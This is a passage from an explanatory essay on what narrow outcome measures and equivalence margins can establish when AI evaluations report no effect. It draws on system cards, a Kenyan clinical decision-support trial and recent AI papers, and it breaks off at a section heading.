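# Showing that an intervention has no effect: what narrow outcome measures can establish in AI evaluation

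## What a claim of no effect says

A claim of no effect is a statement that some change made no difference. Such claims are common in AI evaluation, where evaluators need to know whether a change did harm as well as good. A company might rewrite its chatbot's standing instructions and want to be sure that the chatbot has not become less safe. An engineer might shrink a model to run on cheaper hardware and report that it is as accurate as the original. Researchers might give one group of people a chatbot and another group none, and find that both do about equally well on a task. In each case, someone compares two numbers, finds little difference, and concludes that the change had no effect.

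The *intervention* is the change whose effect is in question, made either to an AI system or to people's access to one. The *outcome measure* is the quantity the evaluator records, such as the share of a model's answers that graders mark as harmful. The *construct* is the property that people care about and that the measure is meant to reflect, such as safety, skill or a patient's health. Safety covers a great deal that the share of harmful answers to a fixed set of requests, or any other single number, doesn't capture.

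Developers base decisions on claims of this kind. In the system card for GPT-5.5 (the safety document released with the model), OpenAI reported that the model performed "on par" with its predecessor and that most regressions were not statistically significant. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims that compressing a model, for instance by storing its numbers less precisely, had caused little or no loss in performance. It found that none came with a preset limit on how large a loss would still count as negligible.

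### A test on 200 requests

In an invented example, a team wants to know whether its new system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message) changes how often the model gives harmful answers. It sends the model 200 requests under the old prompt and another 200 under the new one. Each group of requests is an *arm* of the test. Graders find 12 harmful answers under the old prompt (6%) and 10 under the new one (5%), a change of −1 percentage point (pp).

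Most evaluators would now run a significance test. The test starts from a *null hypothesis*, usually that the effect is exactly zero. Here, the null hypothesis is that both prompts produce harmful answers at the same underlying rate and the gap of two answers is due to chance. The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions are true. In the example it is about 0.66, so a gap this wide would be common if the underlying rates were the same. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less. The team therefore has a *null result*, meaning that it found no statistically significant difference.

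The p-value of 0.66 is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot be the probability that the hypothesis is true. The American Statistical Association said in a formal 2016 statement, which Wasserstein and Lazar introduced in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, that a fairly large p-value is not evidence for the null hypothesis, because many other hypotheses may fit the data equally well or better. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) add in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the best-fitting hypothesis is always the one that matches the observed effect, which in the example is a fall of 1 pp. A true fall of 2 pp, which would remove a third of all harmful answers, is exactly as far from the observed fall as zero is, so it fits the data about as well as no change does.

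The remedy is to ask about every possible effect size instead of zero alone. Greenland and colleagues describe the procedure: repeat the test for each size and keep those whose p-value stays above 0.05. The sizes that remain form the 95% *confidence interval*, the range of effects that the data do not rule out at that error rate. In practice a formula does the work. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for engineers and computer scientists, gives the textbook form, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error measures how far chance typically moves an estimate from the truth. For a difference between two shares, p₁ and p₂, with n requests in each arm, the interval is

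(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

Substituting 0.06, 0.05 and 200 gives a square root of 0.0228, or 2.28 pp. Multiplying by 1.96 gives roughly 4.5 pp, so the interval runs from about −5.5 to +3.5 pp. The team's data therefore fit both a drop in harmful answers from the old rate of 6% to almost none (about 0.5%) and a rise to 9.5%, more than one and a half times the old rate.

This formula becomes unreliable when samples are small or shares are close to 0 or 100%. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a study of biases that language models do not mention in their reasoning, therefore used a variant called the Agresti–Caffo method, which adds a few imaginary observations before the calculation. For the 200 requests, the variant gives a range of −5.6 to +3.6 pp, which is not substantially different from the original result.

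If many teams ran sound tests and computed 95% confidence intervals, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. Greenland and colleagues stress that this does not give any one published interval a 95% chance of containing it, and that the 95% figure depends on assumptions, including that nobody picked the analysis for the result it gave.

Even with these limits, an interval makes readers less likely to make the most common mistake, which is to read a non-significant result as "no effect". Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals read statistical results. In work they describe with Australian university students, 39% made this mistake when they saw the result as a significance test, against 13% when they saw it as a confidence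 interval. The review also found many errors in how people read intervals.

### What the test could have detected

Before sending any requests, the team could have asked how large an effect its test could detect. *Power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if that effect exists. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect that the study would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. At that power, a common rule of thumb puts it at 2.8 standard errors, which is the sum of 1.96 to reach statistical significance and 0.84 to reach it in 80% of repetitions.

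For the system prompt, the rule gives a minimum detectable effect of 6.4 pp, but the rate of harmful answers can't fall by more than its starting value of 6%. The rule treats the standard error as fixed, whereas the error shrinks as that rate approaches zero. Calculated directly, the minimum detectable effect is a fall of about 5 pp or a rise of about 8.5 pp. The new prompt would have to prevent about five in six harmful answers, or more than double their number, for the team to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. To have the same chance of detecting a true change from 6% to 5%, the team would need about 8,200 requests per arm.

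Power is a tool for planning a study. Once the data are in, a reader should look at the confidence interval instead. Greenland and colleagues point out that power computed from the observed effect is only the p-value in another form, and that even high power against some alternative does not mean a non-significant result supports the null hypothesis.

### Three explanations of a flat result

The Office of Evaluation Sciences, a US government unit that tests public programmes, reports in its guidance *Unexpected and Null Results Can Help Build Federal Evaluation Plans* that a third of its completed evaluations had null results. It stresses that a null result does not justify concluding that an intervention has no effect. There are three possible explanations for a null result: the intervention had no effect, the study was too small or too noisy to detect the effect, or the intervention affected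 something that nobody measured.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for authors and reviewers, warns against over-reading non-significant results because the same p-value can come from a true absence of effect, a genuine effect in an underpowered study, or ambiguous data. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles from ten journals. They estimate that 76% to 85% of psychology articles that discussed a non-significant finding treated it as the absence of an effect, and that only 4% to 8% openly considered that an effect might exist but have gone undetected. They counted strictly, including softer wording such as "the groups were similar". Explicit claims about the whole population of interest appeared in 54% to 62%.

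*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), an AI paper on how stored memories drift when different language models use them, does raise this issue. Its pilot compared two ways of preparing memories on 172 items and found a difference of 0.009 on a drift score, with a 95% interval from −0.014 to 0.033. The minimum detectable effect was about 0.033, three to four times the observed difference. Detecting a difference that small would take 10 to 15 times as many items, because precision grows only with the square root of the sample size. The paper concludes that its null result is at least as consistent with a real effect below the detection limit as with no effect.

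A large change can go unflagged while a smaller one is flagged, because significance also depends on noise and sample size. In the system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI put an asterisk on every score that differed significantly from the previous production model's. The score for sexual content fell from 0.857 to 0.806 and has an asterisk, while the score for hateful content fell from 0.904 to 0.827 and has none. This can happen when the category with the larger drop has fewer test prompts, or when the two models disagree on more of them. A reader who took the missing asterisk to mean "no change" would overlook the larger drop.

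Several nonsignificant results together also do not show that there is no effect. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five studies of the same hypothesis, each with a p-value of 0.10. None is statistically significant alone, but combining the five p-values with a standard method gives 0.01.

Sometimes the weakness is in the outcome measure. EGAP's *10 Things Your Null Result Might Mean*, a guide to field experiments, describes a hypothetical counselling scheme meant to improve school attendance. The evaluators use school records of who arrives on time, but the schools define "on time" so generously that almost every pupil qualifies. Adding pupils to the study would be an expensive way to compensate for a measure that hardly varies.

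More data would help with the first two explanations, and statistical methods can show how much more is needed, but more data would not reveal an effect on something unmeasured. Suppose the team repeats its test with 200,000 requests per arm and gets the same two percentages. The interval would now extend only 0.14 pp to either side of the estimate, so the team would know very precisely the new prompt's effect on the share of harmful answers on requests of that kind. It would still not know whether the model had begun to refuse harmless medical questions, or whether the remaining harmful answers had become more detailed and more useful to someone with bad intentions, because the graders counted neither.

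*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a framework for experiments that give only some people access to AI, distinguishes the two problems. Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the numbers justify a statement about the effect and its size. Construct validity concerns whether the outcome measure captures the property of interest. Strength in one does not make up for weakness in the other, and a well-run experiment on a badly chosen outcome gives what the framework calls "a credible answer to the wrong question". To rule out an effect elsewhere, the team has to explain, from what it knows about the prompt and the requests, why any loss of safety caused by the new prompt would show up in this count.

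### How broad the claim is

Taken literally, "no effect" means an effect of exactly zero, which hardly any intervention has. Murphy and colleagues quote the statistician John Tukey, who said that the effects of any two treatments always differ "for some decimal place". *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025), a guide for biologists, therefore separates methods that test for the absence of a *meaningful* effect from methods that weigh the evidence for exactly zero. The likelihood ratio, a method of the second kind, compares how probable the data are under two stated effects. For the system prompt, the data are only about 1.3 times as probable if the prompt changed nothing as if it halved the rate of harmful answers. Halsey cites a proposal to count a ratio of 8 as moderately strong evidence.

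What people usually intend is something weaker than exactly zero, and it can be one of three claims.

The narrowest claim is that there is no *large* effect on this measure. The results from the 200 requests support this claim. A doubling of harmful answers, from 6% to 12%, lies well outside the interval, so the team has evidence against a doubling on requests like these. It does not have similar evidence against a rise of 3 percentage points.

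A stronger claim is that there is no *meaningful* effect on this measure. Supporting it requires choosing an equivalence margin, the largest change that is too small to matter, and then using an equivalence test to check that the data exclude any larger change. If the team considers a rise of 1 pp too much for a product with millions of users, its interval is several times too wide. If it would accept a rise of 5 pp, the same interval would be reassuring about harm. The verdict therefore depends on a judgement about consequences, which can't be calculated.

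The broadest claim, that there is no effect on the construct, tends to be the one that reaches a headline or a release note. Here, it would be that the new prompt does not affect safety, which covers refusals, long conversations, other languages and the severity of any remaining harm, none of which the team examined. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests guarding against overly broad claims with a template that requires authors to state the task, the comparison, the outcome and the estimated change with its interval. In that form, the team's finding is that, on requests like these, the share of answers that graders marked as harmful was 1 pp lower under the new prompt than under the old, with a 95% interval from −5.5 to +3.5 pp. A claim about safety as a whole would need evidence from outside the 400 answers.

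## Choosing an outcome that can bear the claim

The team with the new system prompt recorded the share of harmful answers because graders can count them quickly. Whether that count can support a claim about safety depends on how the prompt could affect safety, so the team should work that out before deciding what to count.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes two ways in which a measure can lack construct validity, the fit between the measure and the property of interest. *Construct underrepresentation* means that the measure covers only part of the construct, as when researchers judge programming ability by a single coding task. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that scores change for reasons unrelated to the construct, as when AI makes essays smoother and graders give them higher marks for it.

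An outcome measure can produce a false "no effect" result. If AI weakens people's debugging skills but the coding task needs no debugging, their scores won't reflect the change. If AI makes essays more fluent but less well argued, the two changes can cancel out in the grade.

AI can also change what a test measures. In an example from the framework, a programming test taken without AI draws on syntax, logic and debugging as separate skills, while the same test taken with AI may measure little more than whether people finished the task. Equal scores with and without AI would then not indicate equal skill.

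Adding measures helps only if they cover different parts of the construct. Several automated style checks, for example, would all fail to measure how easy the code is to maintain. One of the framework's 33 guidelines is therefore to map the causal pathway before collecting data, from a feature of the AI, through the user's behaviour and any intermediate process, to the outcome. Without such a map, according to the framework, "null results are uninterpretable". As the framework also states, nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research, but medical statisticians worked out the logic behind this one decades ago.

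### When one measure can stand in for another

Medical researchers often can't wait for the outcome they care about, so they measure a *surrogate outcome* in its place, one that is quicker or cheaper to observe. *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) distinguishes direct measures of how patients feel, function and survive from the indirect measures that researchers use as replacements, such as laboratory tests and scans.

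Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. An outcome counts as a surrogate only if a test for no treatment effect on it is also a valid test for no treatment effect on the true outcome. The central condition is that once you know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received tells you nothing more about the true outcome. Prentice wrote this for event rates over time. In a simpler form, with S for the surrogate, T for the true outcome and x for the treatment, it reads

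P(T | S, x) = P(T | S)

The chance of the true outcome under a given treatment is an average over the possible values of the surrogate:

P(T | x) = Σₛ P(T | S = s, x) × P(S = s | x)

Under Prentice's condition, the first factor in the sum does not depend on the treatment. If the treatment also leaves the surrogate unchanged, the second factor does not depend on the treatment either, so the treatment has no effect on the true outcome.

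Prentice also requires that the surrogate predict the true outcome and that changes in the surrogate not cancel out exactly. These requirements matter for inferring an effect on the true outcome from an effect on the surrogate. A claim of no effect needs only the central condition, but the whole distribution of surrogate values must then be unchanged, not just their average.

A null result on a narrow measure supports a broad claim of no effect if the intervention can affect what matters only through the measured outcome. A later approach to surrogates includes a similar requirement called *causal necessity*. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* explains that, under this requirement, a treatment can affect the target outcome only if it has also affected the surrogate.

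Suppose that what matters to the team is how many users come to harm because of how the chatbot responds to them. In the simplest case there is one route:

```
new prompt  -->  harmful answers  -->  injuries
```

Suppose 6,000 of every 100,000 conversations contain a harmful answer, and one in 100 of those answers leads to an injury, for a total of 60 injuries. If a very large test shows that the new prompt changes the share of harmful answers by no more than 0.1 percentage points in either direction, then it changes the number of harmful answers by at most 100 and the number of injuries by at most one. The flat result supports the broad claim because the interval for harmful answers can be converted into an interval for injuries.

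Now suppose that the new prompt also makes the chatbot more cautious, so that it refuses some harmless medical questions:

```
new prompt  -->  harmful answers  ------------------>  injuries
new prompt  -->  refused questions  -->  late care  -->  injuries
```

If the prompt causes 3,000 more refusals per 100,000 conversations, and one in 200 of those refusals leads someone to put off seeing a doctor and come to harm, then 15 more people are harmed even though the share of harmful answers stays at exactly 6%.

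A less obvious bypass occurs if the intervention makes harmful answers more dangerous. If one harmful answer in 50 leads to an injury instead of one in 100, injuries from these answers double even though the number of harmful answers stays the same. Prentice's condition fails because the same count now carries a different risk of injury.

Prentice faces this difficulty in considering whether breast cancer screening trials could count advanced cancers instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out carry almost no risk of death. It must also be strict enough that women with advanced cancer face the same risk of death whether or not they were in the screening programme. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet. Graders face the same trade-off when they decide what counts as a "harmful answer".

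So no outcome is a good surrogate for every intervention. Prentice notes that blood pressure may stand in for heart disease in a comparison of blood-pressure drugs but is unlikely to do so for drugs that lower cholesterol. Likewise, a count of harmful answers may be adequate for comparing two filters that only block such answers. A system prompt can change a chatbot's tone, caution and level of detail at once, so it can affect users in many more ways.

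### Why the condition is hard to check

According to CONSORT-Surrogate, Prentice's criteria remain "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice". *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls their main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard.

The condition is hard to check because doing so requires data on the true outcome, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. Researchers would also have to infer that the treatment affects the true outcome only through the surrogate from finding no significant treatment effect after accounting for the surrogate. That inference makes the same mistake of reading a null result as no effect.

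Comparing patients who have the same surrogate value is also different from holding that value fixed. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out why: the surrogate and the outcome often share causes. If two patients have the same blood pressure but only one is on a drug, the treated patient probably started with higher pressure and may be less healthy in other ways. If treated and untreated patients like these die at the same rate, the drug may still be saving lives in some way other than lowering blood pressure, with the benefit hidden by the treated patients' poorer health.

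Many statisticians now look across trials instead. In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) ask separately whether the surrogate predicts the outcome in individual patients and whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. The answers can differ sharply. In 12 trials with 11,955 breast cancer patients, those whose tumours had disappeared by the time of surgery later had relapses and other serious events at 0.44 times the rate of the rest. Yet treatments' effects on tumour disappearance explained only about 3% of the variation between trials in their effects on those later events. In eight trials of another type of breast cancer treatment, effects on a different surrogate, survival without a return of the disease, explained 85% of the variation in effects on overall survival.

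Even a surrogate that passes this check can stop predicting the outcome it stands in for. Buyse and colleagues report that in advanced colorectal cancer, when few follow-up treatments existed, effects on the time before the disease worsened explained 98% of the variation in effects on survival. In a later analysis, covering a period with more treatments, the figure was 46%. AI evaluators should expect their surrogates to weaken similarly, since models and the ways people use them change quickly.

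AI evaluators rarely have a dozen trials to compare, so they usually have to argue that the condition holds. They can list every way the intervention might plausibly have an effect, then measure each one, give a reason to dismiss it, or leave it out of the claim.

### When the outcome is too far away

Measuring the outcome that matters captures effects from all the routes, since they all end there, but an effect usually shrinks on the way. Suppose a tool corrects ten of every 100 medical decisions, and one in ten of those corrections changes what happens to the patient. An effect of 10 percentage points on decisions becomes 1 percentage point on patients. With the same amount of noise, detecting an effect a tenth of the size takes about 100 times as many observations. A null result on the distant outcome may therefore mean only that the effect became too small to detect.

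A trial in Kenya measured outcomes at both ends of the chain. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' electronic notes as they write them. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o and showed a green, yellow or red signal for how serious any problem was. The trial took place in 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi, where much of the care is provided by clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and see patients on their own. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with the tool and 51 without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

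The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. It included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to a hospital or other higher-level care, and harms such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants made follow-up calls on days 3 and 14, and two physicians from a panel of six then judged each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

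Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. The paper also reports that, after adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians*, an NPR story, reported this adjusted estimate as a non-significant 23% decrease in failures, so it seems to conflict with news accounts that gave the raw rates.

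An adjustment can reverse the direction of a result when the groups are unevenly spread across clinics, as they were here. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while another contributed 90 with and 585 without. In an invented example, a tool cuts failures from 3% to 2.4% at a clinic with sicker patients and from 1% to 0.8% at another clinic. If the first clinic treats three-quarters of the patients with the tool but only a quarter of those without it, the raw failure rates are 2.0% with the tool and 1.5% without. The tool then appears harmful, even though it cut failures by a fifth at each clinic. Something similar probably happened in Kenya, where the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. The adjusted figure comes from the trial's primary analysis and is the better one to quote, provided its interval is quoted too.

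That interval includes both a 45% reduction in the odds of failure and an 8% increase. In absolute terms, Agweyu and colleagues estimate the effect at between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients, and they infer that any benefit is probably modest. But the comparison group had about 20 failures per 1,000, so 13 fewer would be a reduction of more than half.

The paper's abstract says that the tool "was safe but did not reduce treatment failure". Both claims go beyond the data. The discussion section is more careful and says that the trial cannot rule out smaller benefits, and that observing no difference in serious harms is not evidence of equal safety. The researchers did not set a limit in advance on how much extra harm they would accept.

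Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that only comments on notes. With the same allowance for similarities between patients of the same officer, a trial would need about 39,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a 23% fall. For rarer events, such as hospital admission and death, the researchers cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

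The results were much clearer for outcomes that the tool affects more directly. The physician panel graded the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan, and both intervals lie well above 1. An earlier study of the tool at Penda, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), covered 39,849 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool.

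These ratings are good evidence that the tool improved clinicians' recorded decisions, but they may overstate the improvement. The panel judged decisions from notes, and officers could copy the tool's suggestions into those notes, so part of the gain may reflect the wording of the notes rather than the care given. The paper describes concealing the study group from the panel for treatment failures but does not describe doing so for the notes.

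The trial's records show some of the dilution. Among 1,000 red alerts it reviewed, the panel rated 92% of the tool's outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. Many patients would also have recovered whatever the officer decided.

The 14-day outcome also has gaps. NPR describes a baby whom an officer referred to a specialist after an alert about the baby's heart rate. The specialist confirmed a heart defect. If the officer had missed the defect, the harm might well have appeared only months later. An outcome can be too distant to show a short-term benefit and still miss important ways an intervention helps.

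The trial thus supports the claim that officers with AI Consult produced better-rated diagnoses and treatment plans, but it does not show whether patients benefited.

### When the outcome is too close

Evaluators can also stop measuring too early in the chain. In the Oxford trial, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical situations, such as having a sudden severe headache (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they would normally use at home.

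When given the situations directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using those models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in at most 44.2%. The comparison group had 1.76 times the model users' odds of naming a relevant condition and did not differ significantly from them in choosing the right course of action.

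The transcripts show where participants lost the benefit of the models' knowledge. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because participants left out symptoms. Of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information. Even when a model suggested the right condition, participants often did not include it in their final answer.

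More realistic tests without people did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but they did well in different situations than real people did.

The finding about what to do is itself a null result. With 600 answers in each group, the 95% interval for a difference between two groups extends more than 5 percentage points to either side of the estimate, so the data don't rule out a small benefit or a small harm. The models are also old, since the data are from late 2024. The researchers expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but were unsure whether users would benefit.

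The lesson also applies to claims of no effect. Suppose a developer updates a chatbot and its score on medical exam questions stays the same. The update may still have made the chatbot better at asking about missing symptoms, or worse at explaining which of its suggestions is most likely. Either change would affect patients without changing the exam score, so the flat score can't support a claim that the update makes no difference to them.

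### Near, far or both

An outcome is *near* if it is close to the intervention, like the ratings of officers' notes, and *far* if it is close to what people ultimately care about, like patients' health.

Near outcomes are quicker and cheaper to measure, and effects on them are larger. They are useful for finding out whether an intervention does anything at all and where its effect disappears. They can also support a broad claim of no effect if together they capture everything through which the intervention could affect later outcomes. For example, compressing a model can affect its users only through its answers, their speed and their cost. If the compressed model gave exactly the same answers at the same speed and price, users could not be better or worse off. Accuracy on a test set captures much less, because two models can be right equally often while making different mistakes.

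The main advantage of a far outcome is that it can capture effects that come about in ways nobody thought of, which matters most when the claim is that an intervention does no harm. But it requires large samples and long follow-up. A study too small for its far outcome will probably yield a null result whether or not the intervention works.

Measuring both the near and the far outcome makes a null result easier to interpret. If the near outcome improves and the effect on the far one has a wide interval around zero, as in Kenya, it is still uncertain whether patients benefit. If that interval is narrow, the improvement does not benefit patients to any important degree. If the far outcome changes while the near one does not, the intervention may be working by another route, or the change may be due to chance.

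Measuring both is more expensive, and it tempts researchers to emphasise whichever outcome gives the more welcome answer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore tells researchers to name one primary outcome in advance, match it to the decision at stake and report the original analysis even if they later switch.

Injuries would be the natural far outcome for the team with the system prompt, but at 60 per 100,000 conversations they are too rare for a test of a few hundred requests, and the team has no reliable way to learn of them. Its best option is to widen the near outcome by having graders score how dangerous each harmful answer is, and by adding a set of harmless medical questions and counting the refusals. That would cover the two bypasses the team already knows about.

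## Deciding how small an effect counts as none

After choosing its outcomes, the team must decide how much each one can change before the change matters. That limit is the equivalence margin, which the psychologist Daniël Lakens and others call the smallest effect size of interest. The team should set it before seeing the data. A claim of equivalence rules out effects larger than the margin in either direction. If only a rise would worry the team, it can make the one-directional claim of *non-inferiority*, which means that the new prompt is not worse than the old one by more than the margin.

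A margin makes it harder to get a reassuring result from a weak study, because a small or noisy test gives a wide interval that extends past the margin. A generous margin removes this protection. The 200 requests per arm in the invented test are enough to show equivalence within 5 pp, but a rise of 5 pp would nearly double the rate of harmful answers.

Medical researchers have long faced this problem in non-inferiority trials, which they run when a new drug is cheaper or gentler than an established one and patients might accept a slightly weaker effect. Suppose the established drug prevents 6 deaths per 100 patients compared with a placebo. If the margin, the largest acceptable loss of benefit, were also 6 deaths per 100, a new drug that did nothing could pass. The US Food and Drug Administration therefore expects researchers to start from a cautious estimate of the established drug's benefit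 and set the margin at a fraction of it, often half.

### Where a margin can come from

The most direct way to set the margin is to work backwards from the consequences. Suppose the chatbot receives 10 million requests a year of the kind the team tests. A rise of 0.5 percentage points in the share of harmful answers means 50,000 more harmful answers a year. If one in 100 of those leads to an injury, 500 more people are hurt. An engineer comparing two models on trivia questions might reasonably ignore a difference of 0.5 points, since a wrong answer there does the user little harm. Using the same margin in a test of harmful answers would mean counting 500 more injuries a year as no effect.

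The team can also start from the number of injuries it would tolerate:

margin = tolerable extra injuries ÷ (requests × injuries per harmful answer)

For 10 extra injuries a year, this gives 10 ÷ (10,000,000 × 0.01), or 0.01 pp.

People outside the company can understand and dispute a margin set this way. But it depends on estimates of use and harm that the team may not have, and it becomes too loose if use grows. It may also require more requests than the team can collect. At a harmful-answer rate of 6%, a margin of 0.5 pp requires about 28,000 requests per arm, while a margin of 0.01 pp requires about 70 million, seven times the chatbot's yearly traffic. In that case the team should keep the margin and say that its test cannot support the claim.

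Evaluators can also set the margin by weighing the loss against the benefit of the intervention. Suppose a company's chatbot answers 2 million questions a month, and compressing the model saves $20,000 a month. If each additional wrong answer costs the company 50 cents in staff time, the saving would cover 40,000 more wrong answers, or a loss of 2 percentage points in accuracy. At that point the company gains nothing, so the margin should be smaller. This method justifies accepting some loss, but it works poorly when one party gets the saving and another bears the loss, since a company's lower computing bill does not compensate a user who follows dangerous advice.

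In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) altered models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, to make the models propose harmful actions more or less often. They allowed an alteration only if accuracy on ordinary tasks that require software tools fell by at most 5 percentage points. They screened on 86 tasks, so a model could solve four fewer after an alteration and still pass. They note that passing this screen does not establish non-inferiority. An observed drop of less than 5 points on so few tasks is compatible with a larger true drop.

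Other researchers base the margin on the noise in the measure. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, had ten professional translators score Korean translations from 0 to 100. Some documents came from a single translation system, and others were patchworks of passages from several, so that politeness, for example, could change from one sentence to the next. If the scores reflect how coherent a document is, the patchworks should score lower. Kim and colleagues set a margin of 3 points because it was about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and smaller than the usual disagreement between raters. The patchworks scored 1.0 point higher, with a 90% interval of −0.04 to 2.05 points. This interval lies within the margin, so the two kinds of document counted as equivalent.

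A margin based on the noise in single scores can be too wide for comparing averages, even though researchers can measure that noise before a study begins and few people would care about a difference smaller than the one between two runs of the same model. Noise largely cancels out in an average, so a gap too small to see in one rating can be real across thousands. In the same study, GPT-4.1 trailed Gemini 2.5 Pro by 2.8 points on the single-system documents, and statistical tests placed the two in different quality groups. A margin of 3 points would have treated that gap as negligible. Setting margins by noise also rewards researchers for using inconsistent raters, because more noise lets them call larger effects negligible.

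Finally, evaluators can take a margin from convention or from another part of the same project. In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) built a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean. They tuned the puzzles until a reference model solved 75%, 50% or 25% of them, to within 10 percentage points (pp), then used the same 10 pp as the margin for comparing the two languages. On the directly translated puzzles, the gap between English and Korean ranged from −2.7 to +5.0 pp across the 12 models that scored above 3% overall, and all 12 passed.

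A borrowed margin is hard to adjust to suit a result, and it makes studies easier to compare. But its original purpose may have little to do with the new question. We can't infer from a tolerance for puzzle difficulty how large a drop a Korean-speaking user would mind. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 49.5% of the puzzles in English and 44.5% in Korean, a tenth fewer. For Solar-100B, which solved 14.7% in English, a fall of 10 percentage points would remove two-thirds of its correct answers.

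Choi and colleagues found that four models performed significantly differently in English and Korean on three puzzle types with matching items, yet still counted as equivalent. Both findings can hold because a real effect can be smaller than the equivalence margin. The researchers state that their result does not imply equal accuracy.

### Margins in AI papers of 2026

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) studied language models that grade other models' answers. It measured how much less often these judges agreed with themselves when the instructions were reworded than when the instructions were identical. It treated a drop in agreement of less than 0.02, or 2 percentage points, as too small to matter in practice.

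In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used cut-offs to choose between two explanations of why long reasoning fails on tasks such as permutation puzzles. If models merely tend to reason at the wrong length, training them on examples of the best length should raise accuracy by at least 5 percentage points. If their architecture is the limit, the gain should be under 3 points. The observed gain was 0.9 points.

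| Study | Comparison | Threshold | Reason given | When chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellibatlu and colleagues | Judges' agreement under reworded and identical instructions | 2 pp | The authors' own declared standard | After the first judge's results |
| Kim and colleagues | Scores of single-system and patchwork translations | 3 points out of 100 | About 0.2 standard deviations; below usual disagreement between raters | In advance |
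| Guo and colleagues | Accuracy before and after extra training | Under 3 pp against at least 5 pp | 5 pp is close to the average gain in another condition of the study | The 5 pp draws on the study's own results |
| Bonás and colleagues | Two ways of finding the alteration to make | 7 pp | A reviewer suggested it | After the main outcomes |
| Choi and colleagues | Accuracy in English and Korean | 10 pp | Matches the tolerance for puzzle difficulty | In advance |

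None of these reasons concerns how a difference would affect someone who relies on the system. That may be acceptable in research on how models or benchmarks behave, but it would not be if a company cited one of these papers as precedent for a margin on harmful answers.

The estimate and its whole interval must both fall inside the margin. An earlier version of *JudgeSense*, with three judges from one company, reported that rewording had no effect on judgments of factual accuracy. With 24 judges, rewording reduced agreement by an average of 5.7 pp. On the relevance task, nine of the 24 judges had estimates within the 2 pp threshold, but for 13 of the 24, the test was too weak to detect an effect as small as the one reported. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not count that task as showing no effect.

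### Margins chosen too late or set too wide

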